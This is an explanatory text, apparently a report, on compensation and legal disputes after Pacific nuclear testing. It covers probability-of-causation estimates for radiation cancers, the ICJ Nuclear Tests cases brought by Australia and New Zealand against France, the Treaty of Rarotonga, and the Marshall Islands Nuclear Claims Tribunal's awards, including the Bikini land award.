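Complete records would still not show whether fallout caused a particular person's cancer. Suppose that 100 people in a town would develop a certain cancer without radiation, and 150 develop it with radiation. The excess relative risk (ERR) is the increase divided by the original number, here 50/100 or 0.5. Fifty of the 150 cancers are extra, so each patient has a one in three chance of having one of them. This is the probability of causation (PC), and the general formula, as set out in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, is

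PC = ERR / (1 + ERR)

Under a rule that requires individual proof, a claimant must usually show that radiation was more likely than not the cause, which means a probability of causation (PC) above 50 per cent. *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, an assessment of a South Korean doctor who had received 6 to 12 mSv at work, uses that threshold. A claimant can exceed it only if the excess relative risk (ERR) is above 1, meaning that radiation more than doubled the risk.

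Consider someone who received 1 gray (1,000 mGy) to the thyroid as a child, roughly what many children on Utrik received, and later developed thyroid cancer. A pooled analysis of seven studies, cited in *Major Factors Affecting Incidence of Childhood Thyroid Cancer in Belarus*, gives an ERR of 7.7 per gray for exposure before the age of 15. Therefore

PC = 7.7 / (1 + 7.7) = 0.89, or 89 per cent.

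*I-131 Dose Response for Incident Thyroid Cancers in Ukraine* found a lower ERR, 1.91 per gray, in children exposed to radioactive iodine from the Chornobyl accident. That gives 66 per cent, so the claim would succeed on either figure. A claim by someone exposed as an adult would probably fail, because the ERR of 0.38 in *Thyroid cancer risk after radiation exposure in adults* gives only 28 per cent for the same dose.

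Now consider someone who received 5 mSv to the whole body and developed cancer of any kind. In the southern Marshall Islands most organs received about 10 to 14 mGy, and Simon and colleagues attribute 0.76 per cent of all cancers there to fallout. If risk is proportional to dose, 5 mSv corresponds to an ERR of about 0.003. Therefore

PC = 0.003 / (1 + 0.003) = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

On the same assumption, a person would need a dose of about 1,500 mSv to reach 50 per cent, which is close to the external dose on Rongelap.

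Suppose that 100,000 people each receive 5 mSv from fallout and that 40,000 of them would develop cancer anyway, roughly the proportion projected for the Marshallese. The fallout adds about 120 cases. Each of the 40,120 patients has the same 0.3 per cent probability that fallout caused their cancer. If a successful claim requires a probability above 50 per cent, none of the patients qualifies, including the 120 whom the fallout made ill.

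Biological markers cannot yet show whether radiation caused a particular person's cancer. *Radiation-Induced Thyroid Cancers* describes a study that found a particular gene rearrangement in 84 per cent of thyroid cancers linked to medical radiation, but also in 15 per cent of a comparison group. The probability that fallout caused a Polynesian patient's thyroid cancer might be about 2 per cent, and finding the rearrangement would raise it only to about 10 per cent.

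The formula can also understate how many patients the radiation harmed, which tends to work against claimants. *ProZES*, which describes a software tool for such calculations, calls the result an "assigned share" because it treats the disease rates of a matching population as one person's risk. Courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made a disease appear earlier, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, but someone whose cancer would have come years later without radiation may not appear among the extra cases.

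### Paying for cancers that the tests did not cause

A government can avoid rejecting the 120 by presuming that fallout caused every cancer of certain types among people who were present. In the example, it would then also pay up to 40,000 people whom the fallout did not make ill. The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which worked from a list of presumed diseases, had made 2,046 personal injury awards by June 2004. Some were for burns and other conditions that the cancer projection leaves out, but the projection is for only about 105 extra cancers up to 2008. If it is roughly right, many awards probably went to people whose illness had another cause.

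Philippe and colleagues estimate that people in French Polynesia who were exposed to fallout from the Centaure test had developed about 10,000 cancers of the types that French law recognises for compensation. Compensating every case at the average award of 70,000 euros would cost about 700 million euros. Fallout probably caused only a small fraction of these cancers, because the doses were a few millisieverts.

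Paying everyone would compensate some people for illness that the tests did not cause. The argument for doing so is that the state exposed people without their consent and then controlled the evidence, so it should pay when the cause is uncertain. Dropping the French dose threshold would also end the disputes over doses, and it would make few more people eligible if 110,000 of about 125,000 inhabitants may have received doses above it.

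A government could instead pay every patient in proportion to the probability of causation. Total payments would then match the harm much more closely. But if the full award were 70,000 euros, a patient with a probability of 0.3 per cent would receive 210 euros, which few people would accept as redress for cancer.

### Harms that no dose measures

The people of Bikini received about 11 mGy of external radiation, only slightly more than the residents of Majuro, because the US Navy had moved them away before the tests. They lost their atoll, though by dose alone they were among the least harmed of the Marshallese. The people of Enewetak, in exile on Ujelang, received about 25 mGy.

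Rongelap's people lost their home twice, in the evacuation of 1954 and again in 1985, 28 years after they had returned. About 117 of them had been elsewhere when Bravo exploded and joined the others on the atoll in 1957. Their external dose was about 22 mGy, too low for most of them to prove that fallout had caused a cancer. They could much more easily show that they had lost the use of their land, because that claim did not require linking an illness to radiation.

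## Did Australia and New Zealand stop French atmospheric tests by going to court?

The lawsuits were only part of the reason France stopped its atmospheric tests. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973, but France exploded another twelve devices in the open air before it moved its tests underground. It probably moved them because it had become able to test its more powerful weapons there and because protest was making open-air tests harder to continue. The lawsuits did more to keep France from resuming atmospheric tests, because the ICJ held that French officials had bound their country not to do so in the South Pacific. That obligation did not cover underground explosions, which France carried out in Polynesia from 1975 to 1996.

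### What the two governments claimed

Labour parties won elections in both countries at the end of 1972 and took a harder line than the governments they replaced. On 3 January 1973 Australia called the tests illegal for the first time, in a diplomatic note asking France to stop and to give a formal assurance that there would be no more. France, which had tested in Polynesia in six of the previous seven years, answered on 7 February that its tests had broken no rule of international law. On 2 May a French minister told parliament that the programme would continue despite the protests. A week later Australia and New Zealand each filed a case at the ICJ.

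The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), an interim order, sets out the rights that Australia claimed:

- Australians, in common with all other peoples, had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by any country.
- Fallout landing on Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether to expose its people to artificial radiation.
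- Fallout on the high seas, and interference with ships and aircraft there, infringed the freedom of the seas.

The claim on behalf of all peoples was the most ambitious because it treated avoiding open-air tests as a duty that each state owes to every other. If that duty existed and any state could enforce it, Australia could have sued over tests anywhere without showing that it had received any fallout. The ICJ had accepted in 1970 that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, but it had not settled who could sue over them.

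The claim about territory was narrower and safer because Australia had to show only that fallout had arrived, not that it had made anyone ill. This mattered because Moruroa is about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland, where the doses were very small. France pointed out that Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee had concluded, in its reports from 1967 to 1972, that the fallout did not endanger the population's health. France also asked which rule of law set the level of contamination it had supposedly exceeded. Australia answered that no other state had the right to set that level for it.

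According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, New Zealand asked for a declaration that nuclear tests "that give rise to radio-active fall-out" violated its rights. Australia had asked only about atmospheric tests. The difference seemed unimportant while all the French tests in the Pacific were atmospheric, but New Zealand tried to use it 22 years later.

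### France stays away

France sent nobody to argue its case. On 16 May 1973 its ambassador to the Netherlands delivered a letter stating that the Court was "manifestly not competent" and asking it to remove the case from its list.

Australia and New Zealand had two possible grounds for jurisdiction. One was the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations-era treaty that sent disputes between its parties to an international court. Australia and France had both joined it in 1931, but France replied that the treaty had lapsed with the League. The other was the optional clause, but France's acceptance of it excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". France had made that reservation on 20 May 1966, six weeks before its first explosion at Moruroa.

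Australia argued that the 1928 treaty was still in force and that a later reservation to the optional clause could not limit a separate treaty obligation. It also argued that the reservation was invalid if France could decide for itself what it covered. If the wording instead had an objective meaning, Australia said, it was questionable whether developing nuclear weapons counted as national defence. The treaty argument looks much stronger, since it would be odd to exclude nuclear weapons from a country's defence.

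The Court never made a final ruling on either route. In January 1974 France ended its acceptance of the optional clause and withdrew from the 1928 treaty. A state cannot end a case by withdrawing after it has been filed, so the two lawsuits continued. But nobody could now use those routes to bring a new case against France, so the wording of the pending claims became much more important.

### The order of June 1973

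A case at the ICJ can take years, and France was about to begin another season of tests. Australia therefore asked for provisional measures, which are orders that protect the parties' rights until the Court gives judgment. The Court can grant them if it appears at first sight that it may have jurisdiction and there is a risk of irreparable damage to the rights in dispute. It does not have to decide whether the applicant will win.

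On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice told France, by 8 votes to 6, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It also told France and Australia not to aggravate the dispute. The Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973) records a parallel order for New Zealand, by the same vote.

The Court required only that the available information, including UNSCEAR's reports, did "not exclude the possibility" that Australia might later show irreparable damage from fallout. A government seeking temporary protection of its territory therefore had to prove far less than a cancer patient seeking compensation.

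The two orders also gave only limited protection. The Court saw no need to protect the freedom of the seas or the right Australia claimed in common with everyone else. Neither order protected French Polynesia, which received much more fallout than Australia but could not bring a case.

France tested in July and August 1973 and again from June to September 1974. Australia reported to the Court that it had measured fallout from both series and accused France of "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order. The Court's hearings on jurisdiction ended on 11 July 1974. Six days later France exploded Centaure, whose cloud reached Tahiti.

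It was uncertain at the time whether provisional measures were legally binding. The Court settled the question only in 2001, when it ruled in a dispute between Germany and the United States that they were. In any case, it had no means of enforcing the orders against France. France could also have vetoed Security Council action on a complaint that it had disobeyed a final judgment.

### Fiji's attempt to join

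On 16 May 1973, Fiji applied to intervene in both cases, which a state may ask to do if the decision could affect its legal interests. Fiji had been independent for less than three years and was closer to the test site than Australia. But it was not a party to the 1928 treaty and had not accepted the optional clause, so it had no obvious way to sue France on its own.

The Court postponed its decision on Fiji's applications to intervene until it had dealt with jurisdiction. In December 1974 it closed the main cases without ruling on jurisdiction, and it held unanimously that Fiji's applications had lapsed because there was no longer a case to join. Fiji had obtained no ruling on its rights or even on whether a state in its position could intervene.

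### How press statements became a binding promise

On 20 December 1974 the Court held, by 9 votes to 6 in each case, that the applicants' claims "no longer had any object". It reasoned that Australia and New Zealand had sued to stop the atmospheric tests and that France had since taken on a legal obligation to stop them, so no dispute remained to decide.

The second step was the surprising one, because France had signed nothing and had not offered either government a settlement. In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the judgment in Australia's case, the majority held that a state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration. Such a declaration must satisfy three conditions:

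1. The speaker must have authority to commit the state. A president has it by virtue of the office, and ministers have it when they act under the president's authority.
2. The statement must be public.
3. The state must intend to be legally bound. Judges look for that intention in the words and the circumstances, and they should read a statement narrowly if it limits the state's freedom of action.

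A state's spoken statement can be as binding as a written one. The statement need not be addressed to a particular state, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The majority based the rule on good faith, reasoning that other governments are entitled to rely on such a statement.

The Court then went through what French officials had said during 1974:

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
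|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office, in a communiqué | After the summer's tests France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions |
| 10 June | French embassy, in a note to New Zealand | The coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last |
| 25 July | President Giscard d'Estaing, at a press conference | He had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
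| 16 August | Defence minister, on television | The government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere |
| 25 September | Foreign minister, at the UN General Assembly | France could now continue its programme underground and had taken steps to do so in 1975 |
| 11 October | Defence minister, at a press conference | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and France was ready to test underground |

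It was easy to establish that the French statements were public and made with authority, but harder to show that their wording amounted to a promise. The communiqué of 8 June announced that France was able to test underground but contained no promise to stop testing in the air. The note of 10 June came closer to a promise but left room for exceptional circumstances. The majority held that later statements had removed that qualification. The president did not repeat it in July, and in October the defence minister agreed, when someone remarked on it, that he had left it out too.

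There was little evidence that France intended its statements to be legally binding. It had always maintained that no rule of law required it to stop, and none of the officials mentioned a legal commitment. The defence minister's last statement referred only to 1975. The president made his remark of 25 July while discussing whether his ministers had known of the policy. In June he had dismissed one of them, Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, for publicly opposing the tests. The Court itself advised interpreting such statements narrowly, and a reader who did so could easily have taken them as announcements of policy, which governments are free to change.

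The majority inferred France's intention to be bound mostly from the circumstances. French officials had told the world that the tests would end while other states were demanding this, and they must have expected those states to rely on it. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it comes close to replacing what France intended with what other states could expect of it.

The Court was more cautious in a 1986 judgment on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. It refused to treat a remark by Mali's president to a journalist as binding, because the two countries could have signed an agreement instead. France could hardly have negotiated an agreement with Australia in 1974 without weakening its claim that its tests were lawful, so a unilateral declaration was the only commitment it was likely to make.

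Because France had refused to take part in the proceedings, the judges believed they had a special duty to find the relevant facts themselves, and this led them to statements made outside court. France's absence thus contributed to its acquiring a legal obligation, even though the court had not yet established jurisdiction over it. The majority relied on an "inherent jurisdiction" to decide first whether a dispute still existed.

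### The ruling Australia did not get

Australia had asked the Court to declare that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific were inconsistent with international law, and to order France to stop them. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974), four of the six dissenting judges, from Nigeria, the United States, Uruguay and Britain, protested that the majority had dealt only with the request for an order.

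The dissenters had good evidence from Australia's own papers, which described the declaration as the "main prayer in the Application". Australia had said that it would not need the order if France promised to treat a declaration of illegality as sufficient reason to stop testing. The dissenters accepted that judges may interpret a party's requests, but argued that the majority had rewritten Australia's.

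They also gave practical reasons why a ruling on legality still mattered:

- France had carried out twelve tests since Australia filed its case, and a promise about 1975 did not settle whether those had been lawful.
- Australia had said only that it was not seeking damages "at the present time". A declaration of illegality could have supported a later claim, which would have suited a case about fallout because the damage may take years to appear.
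- A declaration of illegality can itself be a form of redress, as the Court had held in an earlier case.
- A general rule against atmospheric tests would have given Australia more security than a promise whose limits depended on what French officials had happened to say.

The dissenters' procedural complaint was just as serious. The Court had instructed the parties to argue only about jurisdiction and admissibility, then decided the case on a different point without inviting either side to address it. As a result, Australia had no chance to explain what it wanted from the lawsuit, and France had no warning that the judges were about to find it under a new obligation. The dissenters noted that Australia could not remedy this by filing again, because France had since closed the routes for doing so.

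The majority of the International Court of Justice replied that a finding of illegality would have been only "a means to an end". It relied heavily on the words of Lionel Murphy, Australia's attorney-general, who had complained at the July hearing that France had given no "firm, explicit and binding undertaking". The majority concluded that such an undertaking would have satisfied Australia, and found that the French statements amounted to one, although Murphy had read them differently. It added that Australia had claimed no damages. It reasoned that since France was now obliged to stop, a further ruling would serve no purpose and continued litigation would only obstruct harmony. The judges saw no need for another hearing because Murphy had already commented on the first French statement in court and on a later one in the Australian Senate.

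The dissenters argued more convincingly about what Australia had asked for. A government may well want both an assurance and a ruling, and it can ask for the assurance without giving up its request for the ruling. But it is doubtful that Australia would have won on the legality of the tests if the case had continued. Four of the nine judges in the majority had written dissents from the 1973 interim order, and some of them were openly sceptical of Australia's claim.

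*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (Bishop, 1975), a digest of the judgments for American lawyers, quotes two of them. In one, the Swedish judge Petrén looked for a rule of customary law against atmospheric tests. Such a rule exists only if states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Petrén asked what proof there was that enough countries able to build the bomb had refrained from atmospheric tests for that reason. China had recently exploded a very powerful device in the atmosphere. He thought the many UN resolutions against testing showed a strong current of opinion, but that banning the tests remained a political task.

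The French judge, André Gros, held that Australia could not bring a claim based on "a double standard of conduct and of law", because it had hosted British atmospheric tests and supported American ones. The point was also embarrassing for New Zealand, whose sailors had served at the British tests at Kiritimati.

Australia had reasonable answers to the objection that it had allowed British nuclear tests itself. A country that consents to explosions on its own soil does not consent to fallout from tests elsewhere, and between the British tests and the lawsuit most countries had joined the 1963 treaty against atmospheric testing. But the British tests had also sent fallout across borders, and Australia had not asked its neighbours for permission. Its earlier conduct made it harder to argue that atmospheric tests had always been unlawful, though it weakened the argument that the law had changed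 less. The majority did not have to address the objection because it never reached the question of legality.

### Why France went underground

French officials attributed the move to underground testing to technical progress. The communiqué of 8 June 1974 linked it to "the stage reached" in the nuclear programme, and the foreign minister told the UN that French technology now made underground testing possible. There is good reason to believe them. France had tested smaller devices inside a mountain in the Sahara from 1961 to 1966, but it exploded its first hydrogen bomb in the air, above Fangataufa in 1968, because it could not yet test one underground. To test below the atolls, it had to drill deep shafts through the coral into volcanic rock. It fired its first underground shot there in June 1975, less than nine months after its last atmospheric test, so the preparations must have been well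 advanced when the government announced the change.

A government under pressure also has a motive to say that it is acting for its own reasons. Underground testing made it possible for France to stop testing in the atmosphere, but it doesn't explain why France wanted to stop. China first tested underground in 1969 but kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France could also have used both methods for years, as Murphy feared it would.

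By 1973 the tests were doing France growing political damage. In Australia and New Zealand, trade unions refused to handle French ships, aircraft and mail. David McTaggart, a Canadian living in New Zealand, sailed a small yacht into the danger zone in 1972, where a French naval vessel rammed it. When he returned the following year, French sailors boarded the yacht and beat him. A crew member smuggled out photographs that contradicted the official French account. New Zealand sent two frigates to the area in turn, with a cabinet minister on board, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France. Pacific island governments had set up the South Pacific Forum in 1971, partly because France would not let them discuss the tests in the older regional organisation it belonged to.

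France tested in the summer of 1973 despite the boycotts, the frigates and the Court's orders, and tested again in 1974. If any one of these pressures had been decisive, France would probably have stopped in 1973. More likely, they gave the government a reason to switch to underground testing as soon as it was ready, even though continuing in the air at the same site would have been simpler. The accident over Tahiti cannot have caused the decision to move underground, because the Centaure test took place more than a month after the communiqué.

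The lawsuits were one part of this pressure, and there are signs that the French government took them into account. France sent the announcement directly to the Australian and New Zealand governments in June 1974, and the French president wrote to New Zealand's prime minister on 1 July, three days before the hearings opened. Announcing that the atmospheric tests were ending was useful to France because its opponents were about to denounce it in court, even though it refused to attend. This is better evidence that the lawsuits affected the timing and wording of the French statements than that they affected the decision to move underground.

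Without the lawsuits, France would probably have stopped testing in the atmosphere at about the same time, but it would have remained free to resume if underground testing had proved too slow or too expensive. After December 1974, resuming would have breached an obligation that the Court had declared, and Australia and New Zealand could have returned to the Court. France never tested in the atmosphere again.

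Australians and New Zealanders gained most from the move to underground tests, which spread almost no fallout to their countries. Polynesians were also spared further fallout clouds like the one from the Centaure test, but the test site remained in their islands. The two judgments awarded no money, and compensation for people in Polynesia came only through a French law decades later.

### The Treaty of Rarotonga

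A court could apply only the rules that France had accepted, so Pacific governments tried to write new ones. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, members of the South Pacific Forum opened a treaty for signature at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands. It came into force in December 1986. Its parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, not to allow anyone to station or test them on their territory, and not to dump radioactive waste at sea. Each party could still decide whether to admit foreign ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. Australia, a close American ally, had insisted on this.

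The treaty covered underground explosions, which the 1974 judgments had not, as well as atmospheric ones. Its zone included French Polynesia. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries that signed at Rarotonga had no nuclear weapons to test. The drafters therefore added protocols for the nuclear powers, including one that prohibited any nuclear test in the zone. The Soviet Union and China, which did not test there, soon signed it. France refused and continued to test at Moruroa. The United States and Britain did not sign then either.

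Four weeks before the treaty opened for signature, French intelligence agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, where it was about to leave to lead a protest voyage to Moruroa. The explosion killed a photographer, Fernando Pereira. New Zealand caught two of the agents and imprisoned them. France wanted them back and obstructed New Zealand's exports, and in 1986 the two governments agreed to let the UN Secretary-General settle the matter. He ruled that France must apologise and pay New Zealand 7 million dollars, and that the agents should go to a French military base in the Pacific. France had never submitted its tests to outside judgment in this way. In the *Rainbow Warrior* affair, however, it could not plausibly deny responsibility, and New Zealand held two agents it wanted back.

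### New Zealand tries to reopen the case

President Mitterrand suspended French testing in April 1992. On 13 June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight underground tests, to begin that September. France no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so New Zealand could not file a new case and went back to its earlier one.

A paragraph of the 1974 judgment allowed New Zealand to "request an examination of the situation" if anything affected "the basis of this Judgment". Under the same paragraph, France's withdrawal from the 1928 treaty would not by itself prevent such a request. New Zealand made one on 21 August 1995, according to the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995).

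New Zealand argued that its complaint had always concerned radioactive contamination from tests of any kind. It said the Court had regarded the dispute as resolved in 1974 only because nobody then realised that underground tests could also contaminate the sea. It cited scientific evidence that some radioactive material had already leaked from the atolls and that more might follow. It also relied on newer environmental law, including a 1986 regional convention that required states to assess the environmental impact of major projects in advance. New Zealand said the precautionary principle required France to prove before testing that no radioactive material would reach the sea. This would have reversed the usual burden of proof, under which those exposed must show that a danger exists.

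France replied that the 1973 case concerned only atmospheric tests and was closed. When France promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, it also announced that it would test underground, so underground tests could hardly undermine a judgment based on that promise.

Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia asked to join New Zealand's case. The Marshall Islands could now approach the ICJ as a state, whereas in 1954 its only spokesman at the UN had sat in the American delegation.

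France exploded the first device on 5 September, six days before the hearing began. On 22 September the judges dismissed New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3. They accepted that the 1974 judgment had created a special procedure for returning to the Court, but held that New Zealand could use it only if the basis of that judgment had changed. That basis was France's promise to end atmospheric tests, which it had not broken. The judges would not reconsider whether New Zealand had wanted more than an end to atmospheric tests in 1973. The requests for provisional measures and the five applications to intervene failed because the main request did, as Fiji's application to intervene had in 1974.

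Judge Weeramantry of Sri Lanka dissented. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, he considered New Zealand's complaint the same as in 1973, because the cause was still French nuclear tests and the damage still radioactive contamination. He wrote that the judges of 1974 would not have regarded a move underground as the end of the dispute if they had known what was known in 1995. Judge Shahabuddeen of Guyana sympathised with New Zealand on several points but voted against it. He agreed that New Zealand had opposed contamination from every kind of test, but said the dispute it had brought to court in 1973 was about atmospheric tests.

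The majority was probably right about the text of the 1974 judgment, in which the court had said it understood New Zealand's claim to cover only atmospheric tests. But the court had used that same interpretation in 1974 to avoid ruling on whether the tests were legal, and in 1995 the interpretation left New Zealand with no way to bring its case. The 1995 order did not decide whether the underground tests were lawful or safe.

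### The end of testing

The 1995 tests drew larger protests than the 1973 tests had. Rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and many governments condemned the tests, including some of France's European partners. France carried out six of the eight planned explosions, the last on 27 January 1996. Two days later Chirac announced that testing was over for good.

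Here too France stopped once it had met its technical needs. Chirac had said from the start that this would be the last series, after which France would rely on simulation. He had also promised to sign a worldwide nuclear test ban once it was complete. The protests may explain why France cut the series from eight tests to six, although Chirac said six had provided enough data.

On 25 March 1996 France, Britain and the United States signed the protocols to the Treaty of Rarotonga. France ratified them that September and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the same month, which prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. It then dismantled the test site. The treaties gave New Zealand the legal ban on underground testing that it had failed to win in court, but only after France had finished its tests.

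## What did the Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal award, and why was most of it not paid?

The Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded more than 91 million dollars for illness and injury and about 2.3 billion for damage to land. Claimants received roughly four-fifths of the injury awards and less than 1 per cent of the land awards. The United States had fixed its contribution at 150 million dollars before anyone had assessed the damage, and the Tribunal, a Marshallese body, had no power to make it pay more.

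### How the claims left the American courts

In 1981 and 1982 about 5,000 Marshallese brought fourteen suits against the United States in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government. Their claims ranged from 450 million to 600 million dollars. Lum, Thomas and colleagues (2005) describe the court's preliminary rulings in *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, a report by the research service of the US Congress. The court let the Bikinians argue both that the United States had taken their land without compensation and that it had broken the implied contract of 1946. The people of Enewetak had sued too late over the taking of their land but could pursue the contract claim. Islanders from the other atolls could pursue only the land claim. The court never decided whether any of the claims was justified.

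On 25 June 1983, while negotiating the islands' independence, the two governments signed the Section 177 Agreement, named after a section of their Compact of Free Association. It came into force with the Compact in 1986, after Marshallese voters and the US Congress had approved both. The United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for the tests, which was more than Japan had obtained in 1955. The Marshall Islands accepted 150 million dollars as the "full settlement" of all past, present and future claims, and agreed that no American court could hear them. The Marshall Islands also promised to reimburse the United States, up to 150 million dollars, for any claim that a Marshallese citizen might still win, so a successful lawsuit could have emptied the islanders' own fund.

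The islanders' lawyers argued that the new state could not give up these claims. Under a traditional rule of international law, a government may pursue a claim over an injury only if the victim was its national when the injury happened, and in 1954 the Marshall Islands had no nationals because it was not yet a state. The court called this a novel question and left it open. In 1987 it dismissed the suits, reasoning that the new Tribunal offered another route to compensation.

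An appeals court agreed in 1988. It refused to step in "on the mere speculation that the alternative remedy may prove to be inadequate". The lawyers took this to mean they could return to court if the remedy did prove inadequate. By then, the Bikinians had dropped their own appeal, after Congress voted money for them separately.

### How the two governments divided the fund

The negotiators expected the 150 million dollars to earn 18 million a year, a return of 12 per cent. Over fifteen years that would bring in 270 million and leave the original sum untouched. The agreement allocated the expected earnings as follows.

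| Purpose | Planned payments over 15 years (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| People of Bikini | 75 |
| People of Enewetak | 48.75 |
| People of Rongelap | 37.5 |
| People of Utrik | 22.5 |
| Health care | 30 |
| Medical and radiation monitoring | 3 |
| Running the Tribunal | 7.5 |
| Paying the Tribunal's awards | 45.75 |
| Total | 270 |

Thornburgh and colleagues treat the $45.75 million for awards as what remained of the original $150 million. But the allocations add up to $270 million, so the awards were to receive about a sixth of the fund's earnings. The largest share went directly to the four atolls, regardless of what the Tribunal decided.

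After the fifteenth year, at least three-quarters of each year's earnings were to go towards awards. If the investments had performed as planned, this would have provided $13.5 million a year. At that rate, paying the land awards for Bikini and Enewetak alone would have taken seventy years, without interest. The fund could never have paid for the land, even without its later stock market losses.

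### Fixed sums for listed diseases

The Marshallese parliament, the Nitijela, set up the Tribunal in 1987 with three members. Neither government was a party to the claims, and the agreement expressly denied the Tribunal any jurisdiction over the United States. The law created a Defender of the Fund so that someone could oppose claims, and a Public Advocate helped claimants free of charge.

The first chairman, an Australian lawyer called Bruce Piggott, wanted to run the Tribunal like a workers' compensation scheme. It would make standard awards, share out the money available and finish within a few years. He feared that the legal fees from individual hearings would use up the fund. Members of the Nitijela wanted claimants to have a full hearing, and many Marshallese did not accept that $150 million should limit what they could receive. Piggott and a colleague resigned in 1990. Their successors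 adopted an administrative scheme for illness but awarded what they considered full compensation, even though the fund might not cover it.

From August 1991, a claimant had to show residence in the Marshall Islands during the testing years and a disease on the Tribunal's list. The Tribunal then presumed that the person had been exposed to radiation and that it had caused the disease, so nobody had to prove a dose. People from the southern atolls qualified on the same terms as people from Rongelap. The list began with 25 conditions, drawn from American compensation laws and research on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later grew to 35. Each condition carried a fixed sum, from $12,500 for the least serious to $125,000 for the most.

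In 1994 the Nitijela extended the scheme to people born after the tests whose mothers had lived in the islands during the testing. They received half the normal sum unless they could show that their own exposure to radiation had probably caused their illness. One such case concerned a boy born in 1971 who had lived on Bikini during the failed resettlement and died of lymphoma at eleven. Measurements showed that he had received about 16 mSv above background in 2.3 years. The Tribunal found that radiation was more likely than not the cause and awarded his estate the full amount. This was generous for so low a dose, even though children are more sensitive to radiation than adults.

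In a random sample of 242 claim files, Thornburgh and colleagues found that the Tribunal had made an award in 67 cases, refused 135 and not yet decided 40. It usually refused claims because the disease was not on the list or the medical records were inadequate. A claimant with an unlisted disease could still try to prove a statistical link between radiation and the illness. About twenty people tried this, and about half succeeded.

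By December 2004 the Tribunal had awarded just over 85 million dollars to 1,917 people, an average of about 44,000 each. It paid in instalments so that early claimants would not use up all the money. At first people received 20 per cent of their award, then a further percentage each year. This treated claimants more equally, but many were old and ill, and more than 40 per cent died before receiving the full sum. In 2001 the Tribunal called this an injustice and paid half of every unpaid balance, knowing that doing so would severely deplete the fund.

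### The Bikini award, component by component

The Tribunal had no American scheme to use as a model for the land claims, so it heard them as lawsuits on behalf of whole communities, with expert witnesses on both sides. The people of Bikini filed theirs in September 1993. The Tribunal awarded them $563,315,500 in its *Memorandum of Decision and Order* of 5 March 2001.

| Component | Main deductions | Net award (dollars) |
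|---|---|---|
| Lost use of the atoll, 1946–2027 | Earlier payments; value of the islands used in exile | 278,000,000 |
| Restoration of the land | 109 million already provided for clean-up | 251,500,000 |
| Hardship in exile | None | 33,815,500 |
| Total | | 563,315,500 |

**Lost use.** The United States had always described its use of Bikini as temporary, so the Tribunal asked what rent the United States should have paid. The islanders' appraisers studied several hundred land transactions elsewhere in the Marshall Islands and estimated that an acre would have rented for $39 a year in 1946 and $4,167 in 1997. By that estimate, the annual rent for the atoll's 1,889 acres would have risen from about $74,000 to $7.9 million.

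Because the owners had gone without this money for decades, the appraisers added compound interest at the rate on long-term US government bonds, which brought the total for the years up to November 1997 to 336 million dollars. The Tribunal subtracted earlier payments and the value of the islands that the Bikinians had used in exile, which left 163.7 million. It then estimated another thirty years of lost use at 98.3 million and reduced this to 68.4 million in the same way. The two sums come to 232.2 million. The rest of the 278 million, about 45.8 million according to Lum and colleagues, was interest for the time between the hearing and the decision.

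The Defender of the Fund argued that the years from 1969 to 1978 should not count, because some families were living on Bikini then. The Tribunal replied that being on contaminated land was not the same as having the use of it.

Lum and colleagues accepted the method but thought its inputs were too high. They objected most strongly to the rents. The Marshallese cabinet had set a rate for land the government leased, $2,500 an acre from 1979 and $3,000 from 1989, and private landlords followed it. Rents in the 1970s had averaged only about $500 to $600. The appraisers fitted a steeply rising curve to these data, so official rates strongly influenced what was supposed to be a market price. Lum and colleagues also pointed out that the award included rent until 2027 on about 70 acres that the bombs had vaporised. They would have compensated the owners for the value of that land when it was destroyed,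 plus interest.

They also objected, less convincingly, that the calculation assumed the islanders would have saved every dollar of rent, when most people save only a small part of their income. But courts commonly add interest to a late payment because the debtor has had the use of the money, regardless of how the creditor would have spent it.

**Restoration.** The Tribunal awarded the Bikinians the cost of cleaning up their atoll rather than the fall in its market value, which courts often use to measure damage to land. Market value did not work for Bikini, where people inherit land rights by birth and traditionally do not sell them. The Tribunal also accepted that the Bikinians had strong personal reasons for wanting their own atoll back.

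The cost depended on how clean the atoll had to be. The Tribunal started from the International Atomic Energy Agency's principle that a state should protect people abroad from its radioactive releases at least as well as it protects its own population. It therefore adopted a limit of 15 millirem (0.15 mSv) a year above background, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had recommended in 1997 for contaminated sites in the United States. The calculation assumed that people would eat only local food, because crops take up caesium-137 from Bikini's soil. Without a clean-up, residents could receive several mSv a year, and tens of mSv in many places.

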